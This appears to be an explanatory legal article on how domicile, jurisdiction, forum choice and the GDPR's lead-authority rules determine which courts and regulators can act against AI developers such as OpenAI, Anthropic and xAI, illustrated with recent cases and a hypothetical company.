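# Corporate domicile and forum choice: which rules bind AI developers, and who can enforce them

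## What it takes for a rule to bind a company

Corporate domicile is the place a court treats as a company's home. Forum choice is the selection of the court or public authority that will handle a dispute. Both matter when a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) breaks a rule or harms someone, because such a company seldom operates in only one place. It may be chartered in one American state, have its head office in another, run its computers in a third, sign contracts with Europeans through an Irish subsidiary and serve users in most of the world.

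Arguments about where a case can be heard can end it before a judge considers the claims about AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, reports that defendants often argue that the court has no power over them, or that the claimant has shown no concrete injury. Others point to a contract that sends disputes to private arbitration. The study concludes that "rights on paper may not translate into rights in practice".

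### Law, forum and enforcement

Whether a country can bind a company depends on whose law covers the conduct, which court or authority may hear the matter, and who can make the company obey. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a handbook chapter for judges, calls these by their traditional names, jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce. People often confuse the three, but a country that has one does not necessarily have the others.

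Countries have wide latitude in deciding what conduct their laws cover. A country may regulate conduct on its own territory and conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, substantial effects at home. It may also regulate its own nationals wherever they act, and sometimes acts abroad that injure its nationals. These grounds overlap, so the laws of several countries can cover a single chatbot answer. American scholars once proposed a reasonableness test to resolve such overlaps, but the US Supreme Court declined to apply it and called the case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable". A developer therefore often has to comply with several countries' laws at once.

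A court also needs power over the defendant, which in the United States depends on the defendant's ties to the state. Courts may hear any claim against a company in a state where it is "essentially at home", but elsewhere they may hear only claims that arise from its dealings with that state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court therefore refused to let an American court hear claims against a German carmaker over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas. Even a court with power over the company may decline the case if a foreign court looks more suitable, under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. Courts in the European Union generally have no such discretion, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. A court that keeps a case may still have to decide it under another country's law.

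Enforcement is the narrowest of these powers because it is mostly territorial. According to the American Society of International Law, US courts may seize assets in the United States to satisfy a foreign judgment, even in a dispute they could not have heard, but they may not seize property abroad to satisfy their own judgments. Investigators also need another state's consent to work on its territory. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a law that plainly covers a developer, because the developer keeps nothing within the regulator's reach.

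A complaint about ChatGPT shows that an AI developer, the person its product affects and the regulator handling the case can be in three different countries. ChatGPT, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI, falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The text gave his full name and some details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 the privacy group NOYB complained to Norway's data protection authority. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was handling the complaint by October 2026.

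Norwegian law protects the man because Norway, though outside the EU, has made the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) part of its own law. The forum, however, is Irish. Enforcement could begin in Ireland against whatever OpenAI owns there, but the DPC cannot send officers into an office in San Francisco. If the company kept refusing to comply, only American authorities could use force against it in the US, and they might well decline to help. Having the law of one country and the forum of another matters little to this complainant, since the GDPR reads much the same in Norway and Ireland. In a libel suit, where national rules differ, it could change the result.

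### What ties a company to a place

In law, connecting factors are the facts that link a dispute to a country. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the possible factors for an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. Existing law uses similar factors, but different branches of law weigh them very differently.

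A company's seat is its legal or administrative home. American courts usually place it in the state that issued the charter and the state of the head office. A European company-law register does not reliably show the seat. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs harm that arises outside a contract. Under Article 23, a company resides where it has its central administration, but if the harm arose from the work of a branch, the branch's location counts instead.

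An establishment is easier to acquire. Under the GDPR, the EU regulation that protects people's rights over information about them, it means a stable arrangement in an EU country, such as a subsidiary or an office, through which a company really operates. Establishment is the GDPR's main connecting factor. Article 3 covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens, so the location of the servers matters little. The GDPR also applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there.

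Some American states also tie rules to the user's location. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, not where the company is registered, so a developer cannot avoid them by reincorporating elsewhere.

The place of harm matters most in defamation law, which protects a person's reputation against false statements. It is roughly where the statement damages the person's standing, which for most people is where they live and work. For other wrongs outside contract, Rome II generally applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, regardless of where the company acted or where later consequences follow. There are exceptions if both sides live in the same country or if the wrong is manifestly more closely connected with another country. But Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy. European courts therefore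 use their own national rules to choose the law for those claims, so the governing law can depend on which country's court hears the case.

Product liability law compensates people for death, injury or property damage caused by a defective product, and which country's law applies depends mainly on where the victim lives. Under Rome II, the law of the victim's country comes first, provided that the product was marketed there. A manufacturer can rely on the law of its own country instead only if it could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the victim's country, which is hard to argue for a chatbot with many European users. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological damage as injury. It covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

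Parties can also create the connection themselves by consenting to it in a contract. A developer's terms of service may contain a forum clause, which names the courts for any dispute. The clause can bind only people who agreed to it, and someone falsely described as a criminal in a chatbot's output may never have used the chatbot.

### Forum shopping

When several forums are available, the parties will usually prefer one. Forum shopping means choosing the forum most likely to give them the result they want. *Forum shopping* (Estevez Sanz, 2025) lists favourable law, procedural advantages and more predictable enforcement as the usual attractions for claimants.

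Forum shopping has a bad reputation, and in the 1970s an English judge, Lord Simon, called it "a dirty word". Ferrari (2014), in a Spanish article titled *Forum shopping*, thinks this goes too far. Ferrari argues for a broad and neutral definition because every lawyer considers the best forum before filing or answering a claim.

Other definitions of forum shopping imply disapproval, and Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, shows why they are hard to use. Some courts use the term only when the motive is bad. A federal appeals court in New York, for instance, gives less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court if the claimant made it for "forum-shopping reasons", such as the hope of higher damages. Bookman objects that this is circular and that these reasons hardly differ from ordinary litigation strategy. Another definition covers only forums with little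 connection to the dispute. It is more workable, but it doesn't help when the parties disagree about how much connection is enough.

Bookman's best example is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a 1981 US Supreme Court case. A plane made in Pennsylvania, with propellers from Ohio, crashed in Scotland. The lawyer for the victims' families sued in a California state court. The manufacturers moved the case to a federal court, then to Pennsylvania, and finally won a dismissal on the ground that it belonged in Scotland. The families never sued there, so the dismissal ended the claim without a trial. Both sides had shopped for a forum, but critics blamed only the families.

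Companies, claimants and regulators have different choices and make them at different times. A company chooses its regulator by choosing where to set up, often years before anyone complains. American states have long competed for company charters, with Delaware the best-known winner, and Bookman cites scholars who disagree about whether this competition improves or degrades the law. In Europe, the choice of country can also decide who polices a company's use of personal data, because under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule one national authority leads on processing that affects several EU countries. But companies also have other reasons for picking Dublin, such as tax, language and the supply of staff, so an Irish office alone is weak evidence that a company wanted an Irish regulator.

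A claimant chooses a court after the harm has occurred, and only for one dispute. In November 2026 the Thai news site Sanook described a suit that Klaus Elmfelt Aerenlund, a 60-year-old Dane, had filed against OpenAI. Aerenlund says that ChatGPT, over more than 600 hours of conversation, assured him that Danish law allowed a tenant to stop paying rent during a dispute with the landlord. He was then evicted. The tenancy, the landlord and the loss were all Danish, yet Aerenlund sued in San Francisco County Superior Court. The allegations remain unproven, as Thorsen (2026) notes in *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction*. The advantage of suing in California is that a judgment there would bind OpenAI where it has its head office. The risk is that OpenAI could argue, as the manufacturers did in *Piper*, that the case belongs in the country where the harm occurred.

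Claimants can also change forums midway. In 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student and later the founder of NOYB, complained about Facebook to the Irish privacy regulator. According to Bookman, Schrems found the Irish response too slow, withdrew most of the complaints and sued in Austria, gathering other Facebook users' claims as well. It is not clear that the move helped, since the part he left in Ireland reached the EU's highest court, which in 2015 struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

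Regulators have less freedom than either, because statutes fix their territory and their tasks. They can still act before the authority that would normally lead, or act under another law, for example by treating a privacy problem as a consumer protection problem.

EU lawmakers have tried to make shopping for a court less rewarding. A recital in the Rome II regulation sets the aim that national courts should apply the same country's law to a dispute whichever of them hears it, and Ferrari reads this as a measure against forum shopping. Rome II only partly achieves this because it does not cover evidence or procedure, so speed, cost and access to a company's documents still vary from court to court. It also does not cover administrative matters, so it does not affect the choices regulators make or companies' choices among regulators.

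Motive is therefore a poor test of whether someone chose well. The three questions give a better test, which is whether the court or authority has power over the right company, can apply a law that covers the conduct, and has some means of enforcing its order.

### The example company

The example company is a hypothetical developer used here to illustrate the rules. It is incorporated in Delaware, has its head office in San Francisco, and trains its models in Texas. Its only subsidiary, in Dublin, contracts with European users. Three incidents get the company into trouble.

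In the first, a user asks the company's chatbot about a Dutch resident, and the chatbot answers that this person was convicted of a serious crime. There was no crime and no conviction. The resident has never used the chatbot or accepted its terms. The false statement harms the resident's reputation in the Netherlands and is also personal data, so both defamation law and the GDPR may apply.

The second concerns a teenager in Milan who talks to the chatbot for hours a day over several months and develops a psychological illness, which a doctor diagnoses. The family blames the chatbot. Rome II points to Italian law because the victim lives in Italy, even though the engineers who designed the product work in California. Whether the family can sue in Milan, and which of the two companies it can sue, are separate questions.

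In the third incident, the company trains its next model on posts by its users in Germany without asking them first. The training happens in Texas, and the users' contracts are with the company's Dublin subsidiary. Even though the computers are in the United States, the GDPR still applies if the training is carried out in the context of the Dublin subsidiary's activities.

Anyone working out who can act against the company would take the steps in this order:

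1. Find out which company in the group did what, and where.
2. Identify the data protection authority that leads, and check whether the company has set up in Europe, or moved there, since an investigation began.
3. Look for ways in which other authorities can act without the lead authority.
4. Check the rules that apply to anyone who serves the market, wherever the company has its home.
5. For a private claim, find the courts that can hear it, starting with defamation and then product liability.
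6. Read the developer's own terms for a clause that names a different court.
7. Ask who could get the resulting order or judgment obeyed, and against which assets.

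## Finding out which company did what, and where

A chatbot's brand usually covers several companies. "OpenAI" covers a nonprofit foundation, the Delaware company it controls, and operating companies in the United States and abroad. A court or regulator has to act against particular companies, so the first step is to list the companies behind the brand and work out which ones train the model, run the service, contract with users and hold the assets. It is also important to identify the controller, the company that decides why and how to use people's personal data.

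### The companies behind each brand

The companies in two of these roles are easy to find. Terms of service normally name the company on the other side of the contract, and the GDPR requires a controller to identify itself to the people whose data it uses. The OpenAI row below is based on OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and *Europe privacy policy* (2026). The row for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is based on Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the July 2026 version of its privacy policy, as summarised by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

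The row for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is based on SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) and a June 2026 copy of xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum*. The rows for Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek are based on those companies' terms and filings as of 2025.

| Developer | Top operating company and its charter | Contracts with EU consumers | Controller for EU users | Also check |
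|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, Delaware | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | OpenAI OpCo, LLC (Delaware), which serves most other countries |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, Delaware | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Subsidiaries in Germany, France and Switzerland |
| Google | Alphabet Inc., Delaware | Google Ireland Limited | Google Ireland Limited | Google LLC (Delaware); the DeepMind company in London |
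| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc., Delaware | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited | WhatsApp Ireland Limited, for Meta's AI inside WhatsApp |
| xAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp., Texas | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, Nevada | X.AI LLC, United States | X's Dublin company, for the Grok chatbot inside X |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | Mistral AI | Mistral AI | None for most EU claims |
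| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek, China | Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek | The same two Chinese companies | Any representative it has appointed in the EU |

It is much harder to learn who trains a model and who owns it. OpenAI tells European users only that "we and our affiliates" own the services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for British users lists the owners as Anthropic Ireland and its "Providers", which covers affiliates, licensors, distributors and service providers. Neither identifies the company that holds the model. Accounts filed in Dublin give a rough idea of what an Irish subsidiary owns, and an American company that sells shares to the public must list its significant subsidiaries. Delaware and Nevada do not require private companies to publish accounts, so a claimant may learn the rest only from documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

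A developer can use different companies to contract with users in neighbouring countries. A ChatGPT user in Dublin has a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, while one in Belfast has a contract with OpenAI OpCo in San Francisco. Anthropic uses its Irish company for users in both cities.

The companies in these roles also change. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the controller for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland only in February 2024, so a complaint about something that happened in 2023 starts with an American company. In April 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) were a contract with X.AI LLC, but by late October they were a contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Both are Nevada companies, and Nevada's company register would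 show whether they are the same company under a new name. The version of the terms in force when the harm happened is the one that counts.

A privacy policy is only the company's own account of who the controller is. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever actually decides why and how personal data is processed, so an authority can find that a parent company in San Francisco was the controller. Where those decisions are made also helps determine the company's main establishment, and therefore its lead authority.

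### Where a company has its home

In the EU, the Brussels I bis regulation governs which courts can hear civil and commercial cases. Its basic rule is that a claimant can sue a defendant in the defendant's home EU country, whatever the claim is about. Under Article 63, a company's home is wherever it has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business. An Irish company's statutory seat is its registered office.

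These can be three different places, so one company may have several homes, and the claimant can pick among them. A company chartered in Delaware but run by its directors from Paris would have a home in France.

OpenAI Ireland has its registered office in Dublin, so Irish courts can hear any claim against it. OpenAI OpCo has its registered office in San Francisco and, as far as is publicly known, has none of the three connections that would give it a domicile in an EU country. Owning a subsidiary in Dublin does not make it domiciled in Ireland.

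When a defendant is not domiciled in the EU, the courts of each EU country mostly apply their own national rules, some of which give them broad jurisdiction. French law allows French citizens to sue foreigners in France over almost anything, and people living in France can use the same rule against a company from outside the EU. German law sometimes allows a suit in Germany if the defendant has property there. Brussels I bis bars the use of either rule against a company domiciled in the EU. An American parent can therefore be easier to sue in Paris than its Irish subsidiary, though a French judgment against the parent may be harder to enforce if all its assets are in America.

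Companies have fewer homes under the American test, normally just the state of incorporation and the state of the principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the principal place of business is where the officers direct and coordinate the company's work, which is usually the head office. Large sales elsewhere do not create a home, as *Daimler* showed. The carmaker's American subsidiary sold many cars in California, but those sales were only 2.4% of the group's worldwide total.

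The example company is at home in Delaware and California, but not in Texas, even if all its computers are there. xAI's contracting company is at home in Nevada and, if its officers really work from its Austin address, in Texas. Courts usually apply the same test to limited liability companies like this one, though *Daimler* involved a corporation.

### Suing a company away from its home

Specific jurisdiction is an American court's power over claims tied to a company's dealings with the court's state. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) clarified how close that tie must be. Ford cars had crashed in Montana and Minnesota, but Ford had designed, built and first sold them in other states, so it argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the claims. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without dissent. It was enough that the claims related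 to Ford's business there, because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years.

The same reasoning should cover many claims about chatbots. If a developer advertises and sells subscriptions in Montana and a Montana user is harmed, it should not matter that the company designed the product in San Francisco. But *Ford* does not help people who live and were harmed elsewhere. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that hundreds of people from other states could not join Californians in a California suit over a drug they had neither bought nor taken there. A suit on behalf of users from many states is therefore safest in one of the developer's home states.

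*Ford* involved dealers, repair shops and a physical product, and courts disagree about what the equivalents are for a website. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian bought clothing online, and Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, allegedly put tracking software on the buyer's phone and collected personal data. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else and had not aimed at California. A smaller panel of the federal appeals court for the western states accepted that argument, but a larger panel overruled it, finding it sufficient that Shopify knew the device was in California when it installed the software. That decision binds federal courts in nine states, including California. Federal courts elsewhere may still want evidence that the company singled out their state.

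The clearest AI case so far is *Dow Jones v. Perplexity* (2025), in which the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in federal court in New York. They allege that it copied their articles into its search index, reproduced some of them in its answers, and attributed invented text to them. Perplexity has a Delaware charter and a San Francisco head office, so it was not at home in New York. It asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to California. The judge refused, and *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc.*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains why.

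New York's statute provides two grounds for jurisdiction, and the judge accepted both. The first applies when a company does business in New York and the claim arises from that business. Perplexity rented an office in New York, where some of its engineers maintained the website, and it had a web page addressed to New Yorkers. The judge thought some of the users who received the disputed answers were probably in New York.

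The other route covers a wrong committed outside New York that causes harm inside it. For this purpose, the judge treated the alleged copying as having happened in California, where Perplexity had built the site and mostly ran it. The publishers had allegedly lost subscribers and licensing income in New York, and Perplexity should have expected that because it sought customers there. A developer with no office in New York could be sued this way if it foresaw harm there and had substantial interstate or international revenue.

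The judge also considered whether suing Perplexity in New York was fair under the US Constitution and whether the case would be better heard in California. Most of the engineers were in California, but the publishers' choice of New York outweighed this. The judge did not apply a clause in Perplexity's terms of use sending disputes to California, because the publishers had visited the site only to investigate and prepare their case. The judge did not decide in this ruling whether Perplexity had infringed anyone's copyright.

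### What the state of incorporation controls

A charter makes the state that issued it one of the company's legal homes and determines which law governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. It generally does not decide what the company owes to outsiders, such as users, authors or people its chatbot makes false statements about.

If a charity owns or controls a company, charity law also lets a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, go to court to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later put its commercial business into a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. To turn that arm into a more conventional company with shareholders, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was chartered, and California, where it operated and held its assets.

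On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, declared no objection to the plan, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The conditions went well beyond money:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
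- The foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards and can halt the release of a model. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though the chair may observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI made a commitment to Bonta to stay in California.

The officials got these unusually direct controls on a frontier developer without any AI statute. They could do so only because a charity owned what OpenAI wanted to restructure, so the same approach would not work against most of OpenAI's competitors.

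Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Directors of this type of for-profit company have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic describes a trust whose trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, will generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Delaware law, which governs these arrangements, lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a user who thinks Anthropic has neglected its public purpose cannot sue.

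Some companies have moved their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada or Texas. SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024, and its prospectus describes it as a Texas corporation. Both states are friendlier to directors in some respects. Nevada generally makes directors pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the shares, before suing on the company's behalf. After a move, the old state's courts can hear only some kinds of claims against the company, unless its head office is there.

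Moving a company's charter changes little else for people outside the company. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general and European regulators were investigating sexualised images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, although the contracting company has a Nevada charter and its parent a Texas one. Moving a charter would not free OpenAI's foundation of its duties either, because assets held for a charitable purpose remain tied to that purpose and California's power came from the charity's presence in the state.

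### When the place of training matters

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, server location matters little, so the law still covers the personal data of Europeans that OpenAI processes in the United States. Using servers abroad triggers extra rules on data transfers. For these transfers, OpenAI relies on standard contracts approved by the European Commission, among other means.

Copyright works differently because each country's law generally covers only copying done within its territory. Training a model involves copying the works in its training data, and a developer can do that almost anywhere. A court can therefore have full jurisdiction over a developer and still be unable to apply its country's copyright law to training done abroad.

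In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty, a photo agency, alleged that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Stability is a London company, so nobody doubted that an English court could hear a claim against it. But the evidence pointed to training on computers outside the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped the training claim during the trial. It also dropped its copyright claim over the images the model produced, since Stability had blocked the prompts at issue.

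Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the judge rejected it because the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated images. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the imported-copy claim, so that part of the ruling was not final.

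A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court reached a different result. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics almost word for word. The court inferred that the model had memorised the lyrics. It held that memorising them and displaying them to users were both copying, and that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover memorisation. The judgment was open to appeal.

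The two courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, and that mattered more than where the developer had trained it. If a model does contain copies, copyright owners may have a claim in each country where the developer offers it. If it holds only statistical patterns, they may have to sue where the training took place. GEMA could also show the court that the model output the lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim about output, so Getty's loss is weak evidence of how a court would treat a text model that reproduces its training data.

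In November 2025, an Ontario judge ruled that Canadian news publishers could sue OpenAI in Ontario, mainly because OpenAI did business there. OpenAI had argued that it collected the articles and trained its models outside Canada, and that the case belonged in the United States. The judge decided only jurisdiction and left for later whether Canadian copyright law covers the copying OpenAI says it did abroad. The publishers could still face the same problem as Getty at trial.

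Training in Texas would therefore help the example company more against a copyright claim than against its German users' data protection complaint. A German novelist whose book was also in the training data would struggle to win a claim under German copyright law, unless the chatbot could recite parts of the book to users in Germany. The novelist could sue over the training itself under American law, but the company could then argue fair use.

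### When claimants pick the wrong company

Getty's American case shows how a mistake at this stage can delay a lawsuit. In February 2023 Getty sued in Delaware, where Stability's American company has its charter, and soon added the British parent. Stability replied that the British company had done the work in dispute and that the Delaware court had no power over it. The parties were still arguing about this two years later. In August 2025 Getty dropped the suit and filed a new one in California.

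Company names cause some of the errors. Anthropic's privacy notice for staff and job applicants lists both "Anthropic Limited" and "Anthropic, Limited" as group companies, along with Anthropic Ireland Limited. A 2025 contract form for government customers identifies xAI as AIQ Phase LLC, a Wyoming company trading under the xAI name. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* uses another American company, OpenAI, L.L.C. Registration numbers, such as OpenAI Ireland's 737350, are a better guide than names.

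The right company can also differ by purpose. Anthropic Ireland is the controller for people in the EU who use Claude, but the same staff notice makes the American parent the controller for applicants. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, the Irish company processes data from the EU even if the advertiser signed its contract with a different OpenAI company.

Grok has the most confusing arrangement because people can use it in its own app or inside the social network X. SpaceXSI's terms exclude Grok on X, which falls under X's terms. In its developer agreement, X names X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin as the contracting party for the EU. The same group owns both businesses, but that does not make either company liable for the other's actions.

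In a San José lawsuit described by KQED, three of the four plaintiffs say that Grok altered photos they had posted on X and published the results there. The fourth says that a relative used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. Those images did not appear on X, so the social network's operator may bear no responsibility for them. She is also not alleged to be an X user, so X's terms are a weaker basis for moving her claim to Texas.

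In the example company's three incidents, the right defendant depends on the claim. The Dutch resident should complain about personal data to the Dublin company if it is the controller, but may also want to sue the Californian parent for defamation, because it runs the chatbot. The family in Milan has a contract with the Dublin company, but the San Francisco company designed the product. The German users have to establish which company decided to train on their posts, and the privacy policy may not make that clear.

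Claimants often sue both companies as a precaution. This costs more and can lead to a dispute over whether the court has jurisdiction over the parent, but a claimant who discovers the right company only after the deadline for suing has passed may lose the claim.

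## Identifying the lead data protection authority in Europe

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company can deal with one lead data protection authority instead of one in every EU country, but it cannot simply choose which one. The lead authority depends on where the company has offices in the EU and, often, on where it makes decisions about personal data. A developer run from San Francisco may have Ireland's DPC as its lead authority, or it may have none, in which case every national authority can act.

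The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members are the national authorities, explains how to identify the lead authority in *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023). Authorities apply the test separately to each use of personal data. In one example, a bank's Frankfurt head office decides how to use banking data and its Vienna office decides how to use insurance data, so a German authority leads on banking and the Austrian authority on insurance. A developer could similarly have a lead authority for its advertising and none for training its models.

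### Whether there can be a lead at all

A company can have a lead data protection authority only for processing that the GDPR covers. Whether the GDPR covers the example company's training on German users' posts depends on how broadly one reads the phrase "in the context of the activities" in Article 3(1). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read it broadly in *Google Spain* (2014). Google ran its search engine from the United States, but the court held that Spanish data protection law covered it because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable. A Dublin subsidiary that signs up European users for a chatbot has a similar link to the training of the next version, so Article 3(1) probably applies.

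Article 3(2) of the GDPR can still apply to a company that serves people in the EU but has no establishment there. Such a company cannot use the one-stop-shop, so it must deal with the authority of every country where it is active. It normally has to appoint an authorised representative, a person in the EU who answers for it, but the EDPB does not treat a representative as an establishment. DeepSeek is in this position unless it has a European office. OpenAI was in the same position in March 2023, when Italy's authority, the Garante, first acted against it.

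There is also no lead authority unless the processing is cross-border. Under Article 4(23), processing is cross-border if it takes place in the context of a company's establishments in more than one EU country, or if it involves only one establishment but substantially affects, or is likely to substantially affect, people in more than one country. The example company has only the Dublin office, so its processing would have to meet the second test.

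The GDPR doesn't define a substantial effect. In its guidelines, the EDPB requires the effect to be more likely than not, and processing the data of even a very large number of people is not enough by itself. Authorities look at factors such as distress, damage to reputation, unexpected consequences, the use of children's data and the range of data involved. Training on years of people's posts could involve several of these, particularly if the model can repeat what they wrote.

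To get a single regulator in Dublin, the company has to accept that its training substantially affects people in several countries. If it successfully argues that training on one post among billions affects nobody, the processing is not cross-border and the one-stop-shop does not apply.

It also matters that the posts came from Germany. Under Article 56(2), an authority other than the lead can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. It must first inform the lead, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself. In the EDPB's example, a Paris company's product affects only people in Portugal, and the French and Portuguese authorities might agree that the Portuguese one should act. If the developer used only German posts, a German authority could ask for the case on the same basis. But a developer is more likely to use posts from all its European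 users, and then the case is cross-border even if only Germans complain.

### Where the company makes its decisions

Under Article 56(1), the lead is the authority of the country where the company has its main or single establishment. If a controller has establishments in several EU countries, its main establishment under Article 4(16) is normally its place of central administration in the EU, roughly its European head office. But if another of its EU establishments decides why and how to use the data and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that establishment is the main one.

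The definition does not address companies that have a European head office but make the decisions outside Europe, as many American companies do. The French authority asked the EDPB about this in October 2023, and the EDPB answered in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). In the EDPB's view, a European head office is a main establishment only if it decides on the purposes and means of the processing and has the power to have those decisions carried out. If the company makes those decisions in San Francisco, it has no main establishment for that processing and the one-stop-shop does not apply.

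The obvious objection is that Article 4(16) does not quite say this. Read literally, the European head office is the main establishment unless another establishment *in the EU* takes the decisions, and San Francisco is not in the EU. The EDPB answered with several arguments:

- The exception refers to "another" establishment that takes the decisions, which suggests that lawmakers expected the head office to take them in the ordinary case. Recital 36 of the GDPR also describes the main establishment as the place where managers really make the main decisions about data.
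- The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR allowed a company to have a main establishment even if nobody in the EU made the decisions. Lawmakers deleted that part and put nothing in its place.
- The lead authority is the company's only contact because it is close to the people who can answer its questions and change what the company does. That reason disappears if those people are in California.

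The deleted text is the strongest argument, because it shows that lawmakers considered the situation of an American parent company and dropped the rule that would have helped it. But the EDPB's opinion does not bind the courts, and a company could still ask them to prefer the literal reading.

The opinion is also stricter than the EDPB's guidelines of a year earlier. Those guidelines advised a company that made all its decisions outside Europe to designate an EU establishment as its main one. That establishment needed the authority to implement decisions about the data and enough assets to take liability for them. The 2024 opinion does not allow such a designation, so a developer that relies on the older advice is taking a risk.

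### What a San Francisco developer could show

The company has to prove where it makes its decisions. Authorities need not accept its word and can ask for documents or get help from the authority of the country where the office is. The EDPB's guidelines suggest asking where someone gives final approval for the processing, where the power to carry out the decision lies, where the responsible directors work and where the company is registered.

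A developer can easily make some of these factors point to Dublin by registering a subsidiary there, appointing Irish directors and naming the subsidiary as controller in its privacy policy. The EDPB accepts that a privacy policy can be relevant, along with the internal records of processing that Article 30 requires. But all of these would look much the same whether or not the Dublin office had real power.

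A dated record of people in Dublin approving a particular use of data before it began would be better evidence. The strongest evidence would be a case in which they refused or changed something their colleagues in San Francisco wanted. Contracts and computer permissions could also show that engineers in California may not use European data without approval from the Dublin office. Servers in Ireland would add little, because the location of equipment is not the deciding factor under recital 36.

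How convincing this is depends on the type of processing. A Dublin team could plausibly decide how to check European users' ages or answer their deletion requests. It is less plausible that the team decides what goes into the training data for a new model, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world and the developer's researchers choose the data. For training, many American developers would probably struggle to pass the test.

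The Irish company and its American parent might also make the decision together, which would make them joint controllers. The EDPB holds that joint controllers cannot share a main establishment. An authority could therefore accept the DPC as lead for the Irish company's part but argue that the American parent has no lead for its own.

If the other authorities reject the company's evidence, one of them tells the company that it has no lead authority and that each authority can act. If the authorities disagree about which of them should lead, the EDPB decides under Article 65(1)(b).

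### Companies with only one office in the EU

The test may not apply to the example company, whose only EU establishment is in Dublin. Article 4(16) defines the main establishment for a controller with establishments in more than one EU country. Article 56(1) makes the authority of a "single establishment" the lead and sets no condition about who makes the decisions there. The EDPB's opinion expressly does not address this situation, but its guidelines name the authority of the single establishment as the lead.

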